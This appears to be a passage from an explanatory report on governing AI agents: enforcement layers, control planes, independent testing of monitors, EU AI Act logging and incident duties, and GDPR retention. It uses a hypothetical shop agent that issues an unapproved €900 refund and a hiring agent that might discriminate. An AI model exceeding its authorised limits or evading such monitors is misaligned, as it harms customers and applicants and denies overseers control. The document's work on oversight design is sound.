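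Companies often name an owner without giving that person real control. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. The shop's manager may be responsible for refunds, but if only the engineering team can pause the agent, she can't stop it herself when an alert arrives at night.

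A threshold ties a measurement to a response. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The shop might decide to investigate after a single unapproved refund and pause the agent after three in a week. It should set these numbers before the first breach, because a manager who is already short of staff may otherwise find reasons to keep the agent running after repeated breaches.

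Exceptions need as much care as the rule. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a faulty €350 heater, and the manager wants to raise the refund limit to €400 for that product for two weeks. If she tells an engineer to change the number in the gate, the higher limit will apply to every product until someone remembers to change it back. If she instead enters a two-week exception for the heater in the register of current policies, the gate can apply it only to that product and stop on the right day. An auditor who later finds a €350 refund without approval can then trace it to her decision.

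### Three views of what governs an agent

Companies that sell these controls disagree about which part matters most. Fiddler's article argues that observability supplies the evidence governance needs. It links each risk to a control and each control to a metric, and it says a control without a metric "exists on paper". Fiddler sells software that collects such metrics, and the article draws on a conversation with an executive at IBM's watsonx.governance, a rival product, so both companies have a commercial interest in this argument. The argument still holds for the outdated policy, because without a record of document versions nobody would have known that the approval rule was failing. But the article concedes that a trace can't prevent a leak, because a trace only describes what has already happened.

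In *From Guardrails to Governance*, Parwani (2026) emphasizes controlling an agent's actions before they execute. He distinguishes guardrails, which protect conversations, from governance, which protects execution, and he wants a control layer between the agent's reasoning and its tools. He is a head of product in AI security, so he probably has a commercial interest in such layers.

A more detailed version comes from Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer*. Deloitte is a consultancy and can earn fees by helping clients build what it describes, which works in four steps:

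1. The agent submits a plan that lists its intended actions and the order in which they depend on one another.
2. A policy engine checks each action against the company's rules.
3. For each approved action, the engine issues a short-lived, signed token. The token specifies the agent, the action, its parameters, the expiry time and the version of the policy.
4. A gateway blocks any call that doesn't match its token.

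The support agent learns what the policy allows only after its search, so it would have to submit its plan in stages. Including the policy version on the token is useful because, if the engine had approved the €900 under version 7, anyone reading the token could have seen the mistake.

Both proposals would prevent a payment that no monitor can undo, which is a good reason to prefer them for refunds. But Parwani's layer checks a call against limits that someone has already set, so calling it governance leaves out how the €200 limit is chosen and changed. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since Parwani's layer includes visibility and audit records, and Deloitte calls its design an "AI observability framework" though it mainly blocks actions.

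The third view is that one "control plane" should join everything. The term comes from networking, where the control plane determines where each packet of data should go and the data plane forwards it. According to Fiddler AI's *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks all use the term for their own products, and the research firm Forrester made it a market category in December 2025. Fiddler's version has three parts, which all write to one shared record. Identity establishes who is acting and for whom, observability records and evaluates what happened, and security controls what is allowed.

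The shared record helps the shop match approvals to refunds. Suppose two customers receive €900 refunds in the same minute and a manager approved only one of them. The login system has both names, the traces have both payments, and the approval system has one approval. If the three systems have no identifier in common, the shop may be unable to tell whose refund the manager approved.

Fiddler concludes that companies should buy the control plane as one system, since separate tools can't be reconciled after the fact. Fiddler sells such a system, and its argument supports a weaker conclusion, because the shop can pass the trace's identifier to its login, approval and payment systems from the start, whoever made them. A single system also concentrates risk. Fiddler itself mentions a proxy for connecting agents to tools that was downloaded 437,000 times before researchers discovered a critical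 flaw that allowed attackers to run their own code.

### Should the judge be independent of the agent's maker?

Fiddler's most ambitious claim is that the company that builds or runs an agent can't also certify that the agent behaved acceptably. A builder knows more about its product's flaws than it discloses, and it profits from releasing the product. For this reason, financial audits, drug trials and aircraft certification all involve an outside check. For more than a decade, US bank regulators have required that someone other than the development team validate a bank's models. By the same reasoning, a favorable score from the agent's own vendor may be correct, but it isn't independent evidence that the agent behaved acceptably.

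Workshop participants had a similar worry. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

The banking precedent only partly supports Fiddler's argument. The rule separates validators from developers, and a bank can meet it with an internal department that has different managers and incentives. Fiddler nevertheless says that attestation stops being independent "the instant it's in-house" and that companies must therefore buy it. Its other article recommends the traditional "three lines of defense", in which the business owner runs a control, a risk department defines it and auditors verify that it worked. All three can be in the same company. Fiddler also acknowledges that regulators left generative and agentic AI out of scope when they updated the guidance in April 2026.

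An outside vendor has its own conflict of interest. The shop would choose and pay the vendor, which could lose customers if it fails too many agents. Accounting firms face the same pressure from the companies they audit.

The best reason to build monitoring into the platform is that the platform can stop a run directly, and its monitor can use the model's activations and full reasoning, which an outside judge usually can't see. A company that monitors its own models can also report unflattering results, as OpenAI did when it said Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, and customers can't easily check the figures. Platform companies also benefit commercially when customers rely on their built-in tools, because those customers find it harder to switch.

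Fiddler accepts part of this case. It says the platform's owner is often best placed to build the identity system, the gateway and the telemetry, and that only the final judgment should be left to someone else.

It makes sense for the platform to detect and stop violations and for an independent party to test how well it does so. Suppose a vendor claims its monitor catches 95% of violations. An auditor could plant 100 violations in a test copy of the agent and count the alerts. If the monitor caught only 80, the auditor could confidently reject the claim, because a monitor with 95% recall would do that badly far less than once in a million such tests. The auditor wouldn't need access to the model's internals. The result would apply only to violations like the planted ones, so the auditor should choose them without the vendor's help.

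Like a gate or an LLM judge, the auditor also needs to get the current policy from somewhere other than the agent's own index.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for some of these matters, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. But the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they include rules on informing users. The shop must therefore make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

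If the shop also built an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would most likely be high-risk. The shop would be its "provider" for developing it and putting it into service, and also its "deployer" for using it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The regulation took effect on July 27. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

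The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Articles 72 and 73 are outside that chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But they will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that define that category are among those postponed.

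Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems already in use on the starting date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. If the shop launched its hiring agent in November 2027 and replaced the underlying model a year later, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change, and it would need a dated record of versions to defend its answer.

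### Which duties a trace can meet

| Article | Duty | What a trace contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically log events over its lifetime | Most of the log | Deciding which events are relevant |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs for at least six months | The content to keep | Storage and deletion rules |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps the logs for at least six months | Logs and a record of interventions | Training, time and authority for those people |
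| 72 | The provider monitors the system throughout its life under a written plan | Data to analyze | The plan and the analysis |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | Times and the chain of events | Judging whether the incident is serious, and reporting it |

Article 12 comes closest to a technical specification. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, says that logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring by the provider under Article 72 and by the deployer under Article 26. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record.

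Fiddler says an assessor will want "a complete, unedited record of every agent run". Article 12 requires only that the system be able to log relevant events. Still, logging only a small sample of runs would be risky for a hiring agent, because the company using it would have no record of how it treated most applicants.

Complying with Article 26 depends mostly on people. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes the article as a duty to follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents. The shop's traces might show that a recruiter approved 400 rejections in an hour, or one every nine seconds. That would be good evidence that the oversight wasn't working, but the shop would have to change the recruiter's workload to fix it.

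Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyze data about how its system performs in use, including data from deployers. An earlier version of the law would have required the European Commission to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers can fit the plan to their own organization. The guidance and template are due by September 2, 2027, which leaves providers only three months before the main duties begin for hiring systems.

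#### Reporting a serious incident

The €900 refund would not be a serious incident under the Act, which limits the term to events such as a death, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring agent systematically rejected women, that could well be a serious incident.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, written before the Omnibus, lists the deadlines for reporting incidents. A company normally has at most 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

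The shop could find it hard to say when it "became aware". Suppose its monitor raises an alert on March 1, a reviewer opens it on March 10, and an investigation confirms discrimination on March 20. The 15 days end on April 4 if they run from the confirmation, but on March 16, before the shop has confirmed anything, if they run from the alert. The trace would preserve all three dates, which a regulator could use to argue that the shop should have acted sooner. Companies therefore have a reason not to look too closely, and workshop participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

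Official advice on such questions is late. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Several countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise certain systems. Companies that develop both the model and the high-risk system built on it will generally report to the EU's AI Office, while a business that rents its model would report to a national authority.

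Article 73 also requires a provider that is investigating to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This gives the shop a legal reason, too, to save the evidence before it repairs anything.

#### Logging standards

Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. OpenTelemetry's conventions can't replace it, because they are not a legal standard and most of their fields are optional. Until an accepted standard exists, the shop would have to write down which events it considers relevant and why.

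### Where retention conflicts with data protection

A hiring agent's logs would contain applicants' names, work histories and perhaps details of their health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, while the AI Act requires the shop to keep its logs for at least six months. The shop could break the AI Act if it deleted all text after 30 days, as it might for refund chats, and would probably break the GDPR if it kept every application for years in case of an audit.

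The AI Act doesn't fully settle the conflict, because it and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. Article 26, in the text published by activeMind.legal, sets the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law. The GDPR lets a company refuse a request to delete data that it has a legal obligation to keep. If an applicant asks the shop to delete her data after two months, the shop has an argument for keeping the log, but it also has to show that it needs everything the log contains.

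The shop can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what goes into the log. The log could record the time of each step, the versions of the model and the hiring criteria, the agent's recommendation, the name of the recruiter who decided, and a code in place of the applicant's name. The shop could keep this log for six months, and store the full application separately and delete it sooner. The log could still be subject to the GDPR, because such codes may count as personal data.

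Early deletion can also hurt applicants. If a rejected applicant complained of discrimination in the fifth month, the shop could tell from the shorter log which version rejected her and who confirmed the decision, but not which part of her application the agent had relied on. The shop would need the original text to rerun the agent with only her name changed. It could keep the full text of rejected applications until the period for legal claims has passed, and give access only to the people who handle complaints. Choosing how long to keep the text means weighing the applicant's privacy against her ability to prove her case, so the shop should record who made the choice and why.
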